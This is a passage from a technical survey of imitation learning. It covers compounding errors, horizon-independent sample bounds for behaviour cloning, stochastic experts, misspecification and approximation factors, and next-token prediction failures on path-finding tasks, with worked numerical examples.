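The second is that the learner doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. If it did, it could predict which action avoids the bad state. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that this knowledge lowers the worst-case growth from H² to H^(3/2), a factor of ten at H = 100, and that no method can lower it further without other assumptions.

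The third is that the expert's policy may differ at every step. The learner can't infer the right action in a state at step 4 from seeing the right action in the same state at step 3, so it has to learn each step separately. If the correct action depended only on the state, 1,840 demonstrations of 100 steps would contain 184,000 useful examples. Each rare state would appear about 100 times, and the learner would almost certainly have seen them all. Making the rare states 100 times rarer would restore the difficulty, but the loss would then be of order |S|H/N, so one of the two factors of H comes from the changing policy. Most neural-network policies use the same weights at every step, and under further conditions the bound does not depend on the horizon at all.

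The proof also uses a different task for each number of demonstrations, N, and the rare states get rarer as N grows. The formula |S|H²/N is therefore the upper edge of many learning curves and need not describe any one of them. In the task built for 1,840 demonstrations, a learner with 18,400 would have about a 0.00005 probability of missing a given rare state at a given step, and its loss would be close to zero.

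### Detecting compounding in practice

As with hidden information, a low error on held-out demonstrations doesn't rule out compounding errors. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple policy that steered a car in a video game. Its held-out error was close to its training error, so it had not merely memorised its examples. Yet it failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra data from the human driver fixed this. The same kind of policy drove almost without failure once its training data included the teacher's corrections in situations it had reached itself. This kind of policy could therefore do the task, and the earlier failures came from gaps in the situations the original data covered.

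A direct test compares two error rates at each step of the run. For the first, take held-out demonstrations and count how often the learner disagrees with the expert at step 1, step 2 and so on. For the second, let the learner run, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert afterwards what it would have done in them. If the learner picks a wrong action with probability 0.001 while on course, and always disagrees with the expert while off course, the results would look like this:

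| Step | Expert's situations | Learner's own: each error costs one step | Learner's own: each error costs ten steps | Learner's own: no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A gap that widens throughout the run suggests that the learner isn't recovering from its errors. If the gap levels off, the learner is recovering, and the ratio of the two rates gives a rough estimate of how many steps each error affects (ten in the fourth column). Bagnell suggests using the time over which a mistake propagates as the effective horizon, rather than the number of decisions. A learner whose mistakes last ten steps may therefore cope with a very long run. With continuous actions such as joint movements, deviations can grow exponentially, so it helps to plot their size as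 well as their frequency.

The expert's curve is a control. If both curves rise together, the later part of the task is probably just harder. If the curves already differ at step 1, before the learner has acted, the test runs started under different conditions from the demonstrations.

Measuring small error rates takes a lot of data. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 runs contain about one error at each step, which is too few to show a trend. Grouping the steps into blocks of ten gives about ten errors per block. Longer runs also help, since a test that stops at step 10 can't distinguish the last two columns of the table.

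Disagreement also stops being informative once no action matters, as after a crash. The share of runs that have failed by each step is a better measure there, and it doesn't require the expert. Another option is to measure how often the learner gets back on course. For its simulated maze experiments, *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) defines recovery as a return to the expert's path within 15 steps. Starting some test runs slightly off that path would give a direct estimate of the recovery rate, without waiting for the learner to make a rare mistake.

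## How many demonstrations are needed

The quadratic bound converts an error rate into a loss of reward, but anyone planning to collect demonstrations needs to know how many runs to record. The older method was to estimate how quickly the error rate falls as recordings accumulate, then multiply by the horizon. Foster and colleagues proved that this overstates the cost of long runs. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the policy class Π contains its policy, and behaviour cloning with the log loss trains on n demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

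J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and δ is the accepted risk that the set of recordings is unrepresentative. The horizon H does not appear.

With R = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, a gap of 0.01 needs about 14,000 demonstrations, since the logarithm of 40 million is 17.5 and eight times that is 140. The number is the same for runs of ten decisions and runs of ten thousand. It grows slowly with the size of the class, rising only to about 19,500 for a billion candidates. Halving the target gap doubles the number of demonstrations needed.

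### Why the horizon drops out

The proof works with whole runs throughout and never counts errors per decision.

1. Training picks a policy whose runs resemble the expert's. Let P be the expert's distribution over runs and Q that of some other candidate, at squared Hellinger distance h from P. Training prefers this candidate only if the recorded runs are at least as probable under Q as under P. For one run from the expert, the average of √(Q(τ)/P(τ)) is Σ √(P(τ)Q(τ)), which equals 1 − h/2. The n runs are independent, so the average of the product over all of them is (1 − h/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh/2). The candidate wins only if this product reaches 1, and a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its average. Across |Π| candidates, the chance that any of those at distance h or more wins is therefore at most |Π|·e^(−nh/2). Setting this to δ gives h = 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

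2. The chance of any disagreement during a run is the same whichever policy is driving. One can let the expert drive and ask the learner at every step what it would have done, or let the learner drive and ask the expert. As in the argument for the quadratic bound, nothing differs between the two versions until the first disagreement, so the chance of reaching the end without one is equal. Call the chance of at least one disagreement ρ.

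3. A small distance means few runs with a disagreement, and only those runs can lose reward. A deterministic expert never produces a run that contains a disagreement with itself. Such runs have probability 0 under P and total probability ρ under Q, so they alone contribute ρ to the squared Hellinger distance, and ρ is at most h. Each of them loses at most R, so the gap is at most Rρ.

Combining the steps gives the bound 2R·log(|Π|/δ)/n. Foster and colleagues use a looser version of step 3, so their bound has an 8 in place of the 2. With the smaller constant, the example needs about 3,400 demonstrations.

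Step 2 avoids compounding because it uses the chance of at least one disagreement, which is the same whether the learner or the expert is driving. The number of disagreements can depend greatly on who is driving, because a learner that has gone over a cliff may disagree with the expert at every later step.

The older calculation can overestimate the loss because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose each run has 100 decisions, and one run in 1,000 begins with an unusual obstacle that a candidate policy mishandles. If the candidate acts wrongly at all 100 steps of those runs, its error rate per decision is 0.001. If it acts wrongly only at the first step, its error rate is 0.00001. Either way, it loses at most R in one run out of 1,000, or an average of 0.001R per run. The older method multiplies the error rate by RH, which gives 0.001R when the candidate errs only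 at the first step but 0.1R when it errs at every step. The second figure is a hundred times the maximum average loss because errors in the same few runs raise the error rate without raising the loss in proportion.

Log loss is not essential to this result if every candidate policy is deterministic and the class contains the expert. The policy with the fewest mistakes on the recordings then makes none, and Foster and colleagues show that it achieves the same rate. The choice of loss matters when training stops short of the minimum. A remaining error rate of ε per decision can widen the gap between learner and expert by as much as RHε, whereas a remaining excess in the log loss adds only a constant times R times that excess. But this excess is summed over a whole run, so a long horizon can still hurt if training is imperfect. For example, a network whose log loss exceeds the best policy's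 by 0.0001 per decision has a total excess of 0.1 over a thousand decisions.

### Sharing parameters across time steps

This result is consistent with the worst case of order |S|H²/N that Rajaraman and colleagues proved, because log|Π| grows in proportion to H in that case. The expert's rule may differ at every step, so the class has to contain every combination of H separate rules.

A task with ten states, two actions and 100 steps has 2^10, or 1,024, deterministic policies if the policy must use the same rule at every step, and 2^1,000 if the rule can change between steps. With R = 1, δ = 0.05 and a target gap of 0.01, the bound requires about 8,500 demonstrations in the first case and about 557,000 in the second.

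A policy class has parameter sharing if the same parameters determine the action at many steps. The table shows how the gap scales for a deterministic expert, leaving out constants. Π_h is the set of rules available at step h.

| | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R·log\|Π\| / n | H·R·log(max \|Π_h\|) / n |
| One point per step (R = H) | H·log\|Π\| / n | H²·log(max \|Π_h\|) / n |

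The quadratic growth is in the bottom right cell. Nearly all practical imitators, including the transformers that generate text, belong in the left column. In that column, the gap still grows with H when every step can earn a point, but the total possible reward also grows, and the gap doesn't grow as a share of that total.

No method can do better than the left column in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner's expected gap is at least a constant times H/n. This holds even though each wrong action loses only one point and the learner may question the expert during training. The cause is again a situation missing from the recordings. Suppose one run in n starts on a side road and stays there, and only the recordings show whether to keep left or right on it. If they miss the side road, a wrong guess loses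 a point at each of H steps, so the expected loss is about 0.18·H/n. Questioning the expert doesn't help if the learner never reaches the side road during training.

### Experts that choose at random

Step 3 of the proof fails if the expert sometimes turns left and sometimes right in the same situation, because a disagreement is then no longer evidence of an error. Learning from such an expert can take far more data, as two pairs of coins illustrate. For each pair, a run is a single toss, and the learner must work out from the recordings which of the two coins the expert is using.

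| | Heads with probability 1 or 0.99 | Heads with probability 0.5 or 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Tosses needed for at most a 5% chance of error | about 300 | about 27,000 |

If heads earns 1 and tails earns 0, picking the wrong coin changes the expected reward by 0.01 in either column. In the left column, a single tail is enough to tell the coins apart, and one appears after about 100 tosses on average. For the near-fair coins, no single toss is enough, so the learner has to compare the share of heads. That share fluctuates by about 0.5/√n over n tosses, so the learner needs tens of thousands of tosses to make the fluctuation small relative to 0.01.

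The same thing happens with whole runs. Step 1 holds for any expert in the class, and the reward gap is at most R times the total variation, which is at most the square root of the squared Hellinger distance. This gives a gap of at most

R · √( 2·log(|Π|/δ) / n )

In the running example, reaching a gap of 0.01 now takes about 336,000 demonstrations instead of 3,400. Halving the gap quadruples the number of demonstrations needed instead of doubling it.

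Not every random choice is this expensive. Foster and colleagues replace R in the slow term by a quantity σ that measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward:

σ² = Σ over steps of the average of ( V(x) − Q(x, a) )²

Q(x, a) is the expected reward after action a, as in the definition of recoverability, and V(x) is its average over the expert's choices in state x. If a writer picks at random between two equally good words, Q is the same for both and the choice adds nothing to σ². σ² is zero for any expert that always picks one of the best available actions, even if it chooses among them at random. The gap then shrinks almost as fast as for a deterministic expert. In any task, σ² is at most the variance of the expert's total reward.

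The next table shows the gap for a random expert when parameters are shared, again omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors. In the last row, ũ is like the recoverability constant u but also counts actions that turn out better than the expert's.

| | Total reward at most R | One point per step (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | R·√(log\|Π\|/n) | H·√(log\|Π\|/n) |
| Choices contribute σ² | √(σ²·log\|Π\|/n) + R·log\|Π\|/n | √(σ²·log\|Π\|/n) + H·log\|Π\|/n |
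| No action matters by more than ũ | – | ũ·√(H·log\|Π\|/n) + H·log\|Π\|/n |

Even with shared parameters, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the worst-case gap to one point grows with H² if the expert is stochastic, but only with H if the expert is deterministic. If no single action matters much, the growth is linear for a stochastic expert too.

A matching lower bound shows that σ cannot be dropped from the formula. For every σ² between H and H², Foster and colleagues build a task with three states and two candidate policies. On this task, any learner, even one that can query the expert, has a gap of at least a constant times √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8.

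Rajaraman and colleagues had earlier proved a faster rate for random experts, of order |S|H²·log(N)/N. Their result averages over many possible sets of recordings. A learner that copies the observed share of heads is typically off by 0.5/√n, but it overshoots about as often as it undershoots, so its average gap is zero. The slower rate better describes what happens when someone trains one system from one set of recordings. Foster and colleagues also suspect that the faster average rate requires a small table of states and doesn't extend to general policy classes.

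Randomness plays a different role in methods that learn by acting. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) studies a learner that acts in its environment during training, which compares its runs with the expert's. The fast rate holds when the environment is deterministic and the slow rate when it is random, so for this learner, randomness in the environment makes demonstrations less informative.

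Noise in the recordings is a separate and potentially worse problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), noise replaces the expert's intended action with probability η at each step, and the learner has to match the expert without the noise. Even if the learner knows the kind of noise and its rate, the paper's guarantee for cloning contains a factor of (1 − η)^(−H−2). At η = 0.01, this factor is about 2.8 for H = 100 decisions and about 24,000 for H = 1,000. Horizon independence therefore applies only when the recordings are clean or the learner may reproduce the noise.

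### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested whether the gap stays the same as runs get longer. Each learner had its expert's architecture but started from fresh random weights. They scaled rewards so the expert earned about 1 at every run length.

In Walker2d, the task is to make a simulated two-legged figure walk to the right. The state consists of 17 numbers and the action of six, one for each joint. The expert was a small network trained by reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps. It was deterministic because it always took its average action. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, the state is the screen image and there are nine possible actions. The expert was an existing trained agent that always took its most probable action. In both tasks, runs lasted from 50 to 500 steps.

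With the number of demonstrations fixed, the gap hardly changed with run length in Walker2d and shrank slightly with longer runs in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer runs helped because they contain more examples. The decrease is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the gap.

These conditions are favourable, since the learner's architecture could certainly represent the expert and the difficulty of the task didn't change with its length. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to Walker2d, because the learner spreads its probability over a continuous range of movements while the expert puts all of its probability on one. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) points out that the log loss can't in general handle deterministic experts with continuous actions. The flat curves are encouraging, but the Beamrider result is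 the cleaner test of the theory.

In the text experiment, by contrast, the gap grew with H at a fixed number of demonstrations, even though a transformer shares its weights across steps. A small transformer had to complete a sequence of round, square and curly brackets by writing exactly H more symbols, so that every bracket closed in the right order. A valid sequence earned 1 and anything else 0. The expert and the learner both had six layers and three attention heads.

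Foster and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the expert. Longer sequences can have deeper nesting, so the expert has more to represent and the learner needs a richer class, which raises log|Π|. They measured a rough proxy for complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, and found that it rose with H. In a simple game of steering a car between obstacles, the proxy and the gap both rose much less. This fits the theory, but two tasks and an indirect proxy are weak evidence, and other things also change when a sequence gets longer. In practice, a longer horizon can raise the data requirement when longer tasks are also harder.

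### When any correct answer will do

All of these bounds assume a small policy class that contains the expert, which is demanding for tasks like worked mathematics. A proof can have millions of acceptable versions, and which one a particular student writes depends on taste and habit. Describing what makes an answer correct may be easier than describing how that student writes.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025), the learner sees questions, each with one correct answer from an expert, and must then give a correct answer to new questions. It doesn't have to reproduce the expert's style. The learner has a class of candidate marking schemes instead of a class of policies. Each scheme defines which answers are correct for every question. One of the schemes is the true one, and the expert may choose among the answers it marks correct in any way.

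Maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising the log loss, can fail here even with two schemes. Suppose every question has the possible answers 0 and 1. Only 0 is correct under the strict scheme, while both are correct under the lenient one. The strict scheme is the true one, so every demonstrated answer is 0, which is also correct under the lenient scheme. If the policy class contains every way of answering correctly under either scheme, the likelihood is highest for policies that always answer 0 to the demonstrated questions. The likelihood doesn't depend on how a policy answers new questions, so a policy that answers 1 to all of them fits just as well. A sensible training algorithm might happen to choose 0 anyway, but minimising the log loss doesn't require it.

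Shrinking the class doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the class has one policy per scheme, which picks uniformly at random among the answers that the scheme accepts. For a single question, scheme A accepts 101 answers and scheme B accepts 100, with only one answer in common. A is the true scheme, and the expert always gives the common answer. Each demonstration has probability 1/101 under A's policy and 1/100 under B's, so maximum likelihood picks B after any number of demonstrations. B's policy is then right 1 per cent of the time, although repeating the expert's answer would have been right every time. Maximum likelihood fails here because the class assumes that the expert picks evenly among the accepted answers, and this expert doesn't.

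The replacement that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every marking scheme. All weights start at 1, and the learner goes through the demonstrations once:

1. It reads the question and gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting every scheme that accepts that answer.
2. It sees the expert's answer, and sets the weight of every scheme that rejects that answer to zero.
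3. It doubles the weight of every scheme that accepts the expert's answer but rejects its own. The other weights stay as they are.

Although the learner never finds out whether its own answers were right, the number of mistakes it makes is at most log₂ of the number of schemes, or 19 for a million schemes. The learner chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so the schemes that accept only the expert's answer weigh no more than the schemes that accept only the learner's. The first group's weight then doubles and the second group's goes to zero, so the total weight can't grow. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme. After M mistakes that weight is 2^M, and it can't exceed the initial total of one million.

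The doubling makes the method efficient. A plain majority vote among the schemes that still fit the demonstrations can make nearly as many mistakes as there are schemes. If the learner may submit k answers and needs only one to be right, the number of mistakes a variant of the method makes is at most the base-(k + 1) logarithm of the number of schemes. With ten answers and a million schemes, that is at most five mistakes.

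To get a policy for new questions, the learner stores the version of itself from each step of training and picks one at random for each question. If the expert is always right, then with m demonstrations and a class G of marking schemes, the gap is at most

( 16·log|G| + 12·log(2/δ) ) / m

For a million schemes, δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01, this bound is about 26,500 demonstrations. It doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has. If the expert gets one in ten answers wrong, the bound for matching it to within 0.01 rises to about 3.2 million.

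The larger drawback is the computation required. The method has to store and update a weight for every scheme. This is easy for a million schemes but impossible when each setting of a neural network's parameters is a scheme, because the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The method also has to search all possible answers for the one with the most support. Joshi and colleagues hope for practical approximations but leave open whether any would beat ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. Their setting also includes cases in which a learner can match the expert's reward but not its distribution over answers. If every answer to every question is correct, for example, a learner earns full reward with no data, but no amount of data lets it match the expert's distribution on questions it hasn't seen.

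### Estimating a data requirement

For a small, well-defined policy class, the formulas give a usable first estimate.

1. Express the target gap as a share of the total reward R, for example 0.01.
2. Decide whether the expert makes random choices that affect the reward. If it doesn't, the requirement is roughly log|Π| divided by the gap. If it does, divide by the square of the gap.
3. Estimate log|Π|. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the usual rule for a policy with d adjustable numbers, which is about d·log(1/ε), where ε is the precision that matters. A longer run needs finer precision, but this adds only a logarithm of H.
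4. Multiply by a constant between 2 and 8.

For neural networks, step 3 greatly overestimates how many demonstrations are needed. With 32 bits for each weight, log|Π| is about 22 times the number of weights. A network like the one used in Walker2d, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has about 5,700 weights, so step 3 would require ten million demonstrations for a gap of 0.1. Foster and colleagues trained it on 500 in one of their tests, where the bound on the gap would be about 2,000 on a scale where the expert earns 1. Networks evidently learn from far less data than a count of their weights implies, but there is no accepted formula to use instead.

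It is better to measure a learning curve by plotting the gap against the number of demonstrations, n, on logarithmic axes. Suppose the gap is 0.16 with 500 demonstrations. If it falls to 0.08 with 1,000, it is shrinking like 1/n, and reaching 0.01 should take about 8,000. If it takes 2,000 demonstrations to reach 0.08, the gap is shrinking like 1/√n, and reaching 0.01 should take about 128,000.

Testing a learner requires complete runs of the task as well as held-out demonstrations. In Walker2d, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, Foster and colleagues found that log loss on held-out data tracked the learner's reward closely, and that squared error tracked it less well. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls for full-task runs too, because demonstrations may contain errors and mix the styles of different operators. A strict target requires many runs. If the expert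 and the learner each succeed about nine times in ten, measuring the difference between their success rates to within 0.01 takes about 7,200 runs of each.

The horizon, the number of recordings and usually the range of the reward are known in advance. The effective size of a network's policy class is unknown, and so is σ, because calculating it would require knowing how much each of the expert's choices was worth. The number of independent demonstrations is also uncertain, since fifty runs by one operator on one afternoon may give the learner little more information than ten. Every bound for cloning given here assumes that the class contains the expert's policy, which is the hardest of these to establish.

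## When the model cannot represent the expert

When the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, some error remains even with unlimited demonstrations. Training with the log loss may also produce a policy much worse than the best one in the class, and the gap between the two can grow with the length of the run.

### The approximation factor

Rohatgi and colleagues compare the learner with the best policy in its class. Their guarantees have the form

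Hel²(learner, expert) ≤ C · Hel²(best policy in the class, expert) + a term that goes to zero as n grows

Both distances compare distributions over whole runs. The approximation factor C, which is at least 1, limits how many times worse than the best available policy the learner can be once it has enough data. Under realizability, the best policy has distance zero, so only the last term remains.

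Suppose the best policy has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from the expert and C is 100. With unlimited data, the learner's squared distance is then at most 0.01. The learner therefore loses at most 1 per cent of the largest possible reward if the expert is deterministic, and at most 10 per cent if the expert is stochastic.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies learners that work under different conditions from those in the recordings. For deterministic policies, it measures misspecification as the probability of departing from the expert at some point in a run. It takes the larger of the values under the old and new conditions, because a policy class can be adequate for the former but not the latter.

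### Why the log loss can choose the wrong policy

Suppose a deterministic expert makes 100 decisions per run, and one run in 10,000 involves a rare task. The learner's policy class contains only two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on ordinary tasks, but on the rare task it gives each correct action a probability of 0.01. Policy B chooses a wrong first action in 4 per cent of all runs and is otherwise perfect.

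A departs from the expert in about 0.01 per cent of runs and B in 4 per cent, so A is far better. Their average log losses per run are:

- A: 0.0001 × 100 × log(100) = 0.046
- B: log(1/0.96) = 0.041

Training therefore picks B, and more data only makes this choice more certain. When A fails a run at the first decision, the log loss still penalizes it for all 100 decisions. This penalty grows with the horizon, although the number of failed runs doesn't.

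| Decisions per run | A's average log loss | Failure rate below which training prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0046 | 0.46% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 37% |

This is a simplified version of a construction that Rohatgi and colleagues use to show that C must grow like H·log W for the log loss. W, which is 100 here, is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and any candidate's probability for the same action. If A gave the correct actions probability zero, a single recording of the rare task would rule it out, however bad the alternative, so no finite C would exist.

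A small sample can also lead training to choose the wrong policy. About 95 per cent of sets of 460 demonstrations don't include the rare task, and training on them correctly chooses A. But if the rare task appears once, A's total loss jumps to about 460, and training would choose even a policy that fails in 60 per cent of runs over A. For this reason, the guarantee for the plain log loss has a factor of 1/δ in C, where δ is the accepted risk of an unrepresentative sample.

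### What a better objective can achieve

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the recordings contain enough information to keep C constant, whatever the horizon. They use a method from statistics called the ρ-estimator, which compares policies in pairs. For a policy π and a rival π′, it adds up the following score over the demonstrations:

( √Q′ − √Q ) / ( √Q′ + √Q )

Q and Q′ are the probabilities of the whole recorded run under π and π′. A positive total favours the rival. For each policy, the method finds the largest total that any rival has against it, then picks the policy for which this total is smallest. Like the log loss, the method needs no model of the world.

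Each run adds between −1 and 1 to the total, so one rare run can't outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. When B is the rival to A, an ordinary run scores −0.0102 and a rare run scores almost 1. The average is 0.0001 − 0.0102, or about −0.01, so the method correctly picks A. The constant in the proof is 68, which is large but doesn't grow with H.

The drawback is computation. For a neural network, the method would have to find the strongest rival among all settings of the weights, and repeat this for every policy it considers. Two modifications of the log loss are more practical:

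- Cross-validation. The demonstrations are in several parts. Log-loss training on some of the parts gives a handful of policies, and the pairwise score on the remaining parts selects one of them. About four policies are enough at δ = 0.05. This removes the factor of 1/δ, because an unlucky recording spoils only the policy trained on it.
- Smoothing. The loss uses a mixture of the learner's and the expert's probabilities, with a tiny weight of 1/(H²n) on the expert's. With 100 decisions and 10,000 demonstrations, no decision by a deterministic expert can then cost more than about 18.4, even if the learner gives it probability zero. This requires the expert's probabilities, which are available when the expert is another model but not when it is a person.

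With either modification, C still grows roughly in proportion to H.

### The barrier for next-token objectives

Changing the loss used for each token wouldn't solve the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues use a guessing game to prove that if a policy class has separate parameters for each step, any objective that adds up losses over the steps has a C of at least order H in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

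The prompt is a random string of H binary digits, and the expert answers every prompt with the same string. The learner builds its policy by picking one complete string, called a guess, for each step. At step h, the policy writes digit h of that step's guess, unless the prompt is identical to the guess, in which case it writes an error symbol. Each distinct guess therefore makes the policy fail on one prompt.

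Take H = 4 and let the expert's answer be 1011. The best policy uses 1011 as its guess at all four steps, and fails on one of the 16 prompts. A learner that fits one step at a time has to choose its first guess knowing only the first digit:

| Step | Expert's digits so far | Learner's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1000 |
| 3 | 101 | 1010 |
| 4 | 1011 | 1011 |

Each guess is correct for its own step, but the learner has used three different guesses and fails on three prompts instead of one. In a longer run, the next digit contradicts the current guess about half the time, so the number of guesses and C are both about H/2. Scoring whole answers could reveal that using the same guess throughout is better.

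This example has limited practical importance. At H = 100, the best policy fails on one prompt in 2^100, and failing 50 times as often would still be unnoticeable. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger example as an open problem. The example also uses separate parameters for each step, whereas most neural networks share weights across steps. The example with policies A and B is more worrying for ordinary training because its failure rates are realistic and it doesn't depend on separate parameters.

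### Trading computation for accuracy

A completely different kind of efficient algorithm might still avoid the barrier. Rohatgi and colleagues examine this possibility for autoregressive linear models, in which the probability of the next token is proportional to exp(θ·φ). φ is a fixed list of numbers describing the text so far and the candidate token, and training adjusts only the weights θ. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. Minimising the log loss is easy for these models, so any remaining difficulty comes from misspecification.

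They prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve a sub-polynomial C, meaning one that grows more slowly than every fixed power of H. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption about learning parities with noise. In that problem, each example is a string of bits with a label that records whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. The assumption is that distinguishing these labels from coin tosses takes nearly exponential time. The result leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could reach √H, and it doesn't apply if the learner knows the expert's probabilities.

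Partial improvement is possible when the vocabulary has only two tokens. The learner can treat K tokens as one unit, learn each unit with a constant approximation factor, and combine the H/K units, which reduces C to order H/K. The running time is polynomial for any fixed K but increases steeply with K.

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants.

| Method | Growth of C | Requirements |
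|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H·log W / δ | No candidate gives the expert's actions extremely low probability |
| Log loss with cross-validation | H·log W | Same |
| Smoothed log loss | H·log(Hn) / δ | The expert's probabilities |
| ρ-estimator | Constant | A search over pairs of policies |
| Units of K tokens | H/K | A linear model, two possible tokens, and much more computation |

These guarantees are useful only if some policy in the class is close to the expert over whole runs. Squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, so if the best language model is at distance 1 from human writers over a full page, even C = 2 guarantees nothing. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that this measure is meaningful for training on general text. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* instead requires good performance under every reward in a chosen class, which can be weaker than matching the whole distribution.

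### When training misses a plan the model could represent

A model may also fail to match an expert that it could represent. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrate this with a path-finding task. Several separate paths lead out from a start node. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. For example:

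- Connections: 52→18, 7→4, 31→52, 66→90, 7→31, 4→66
- Start 7, goal 90
- Answer: 7, 4, 66, 90

The only real decision is whether to go from 7 to 4 or to 31. The simplest way to decide is to work backwards from 90 to 66 to 4. After that, only one connection leads onwards from each node.

In ordinary next-token training, also called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. When it predicts node 66, its input already contains node 4, so it can look up the connection that begins with 4. It can predict every node after the first choice this way without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

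Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first choice still provides a training signal for working backwards. The signal is weak because the model has to get every backward step right before its first choice improves. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning the whole procedure from this signal alone can require searching a number of combinations that grows exponentially with path length.

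The experimenters trained a small transformer, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 examples. All three did little better than choosing a path at random, even though the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. When given a random first node, the models followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with 20 paths, where the models struggled to fit even the training data.

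The experimenters then tried two changes. One replaced the correct answer in the model's input with meaningless placeholder tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. The other kept ordinary training but reversed the answer, so that the model started from the goal. These are the percentages of complete paths that GPT-2 Large got right:

| Paths | Nodes per path, including the start | Ordinary training | Placeholder input | Reversed answer |
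|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

GPT-2 Large's success with placeholder input shows that it can work out an entire path before writing the first node, at least on the easier graphs. So under ordinary training on those graphs, it failed to learn a solution it could represent. But the small transformer succeeded with placeholder input only on the easiest graph, and Mamba never did. Reversing the answer works more widely, but someone has to know in advance which order makes the task easy.

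The models fitted most of the training sets perfectly, but they had memorised the first choices instead of finding a rule that works on new graphs. Compounding errors don't explain these failures, because when the small transformer received the correct first node, its accuracy barely fell even on paths of length 40. The failures are also consistent with the guarantees under realizability, which become weak when the policy class is as large as a neural network's.

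Later experiments have reproduced the failure and found more ways to avoid it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found chance-level accuracy with next-token training, and that the first node is hard to learn even on its own. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that earlier work proved this kind of transformer can express the solution, but treats whether ordinary next-token training can find it as an open question.

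Additional training targets can help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained small transformers to predict both the next token and the order in which upcoming tokens will appear. On graphs with five paths of length five, only this method reached perfect test accuracy. Models that directly predicted several future tokens failed, despite having more parameters.

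The amount of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the original 200,000 examples, while some other studies generated new graphs for every training batch. The paper attributes the weaker results of two competing methods in its tests to this difference. Its own method, which also trains the model to predict its internal state, seemed to help, but the paper calls the evidence inconclusive.

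It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might never learn to plan a plot twist, because the earlier chapters in its input make the resolution easy to predict. They didn't test this idea or any very large models. But models learned three-digit addition from fewer examples with placeholder input than with ordinary training, so the problem isn't confined to graphs.

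### Telling misspecification from too little data

More demonstrations reduce the error that comes from limited data but not the error that comes from misspecification. A larger model can reduce misspecification but may need more data. Varying both therefore helps to separate the two. Suppose the error of a small model is 0.04 + 20/n and that of a larger model is 0.005 + 60/n:

| Demonstrations | Small model's error | Larger model's error |
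|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 8,000 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

With 500 demonstrations, the small model looks better, so someone who tested only at that point would reject the larger one. By 8,000, the small model has almost stopped improving while the larger one is still getting better, which suggests that the small model can't represent the expert. If both curves were still falling steeply, collecting more demonstrations would be the more useful next step. Real learning curves are noisier, so each point should be an average of several training runs.

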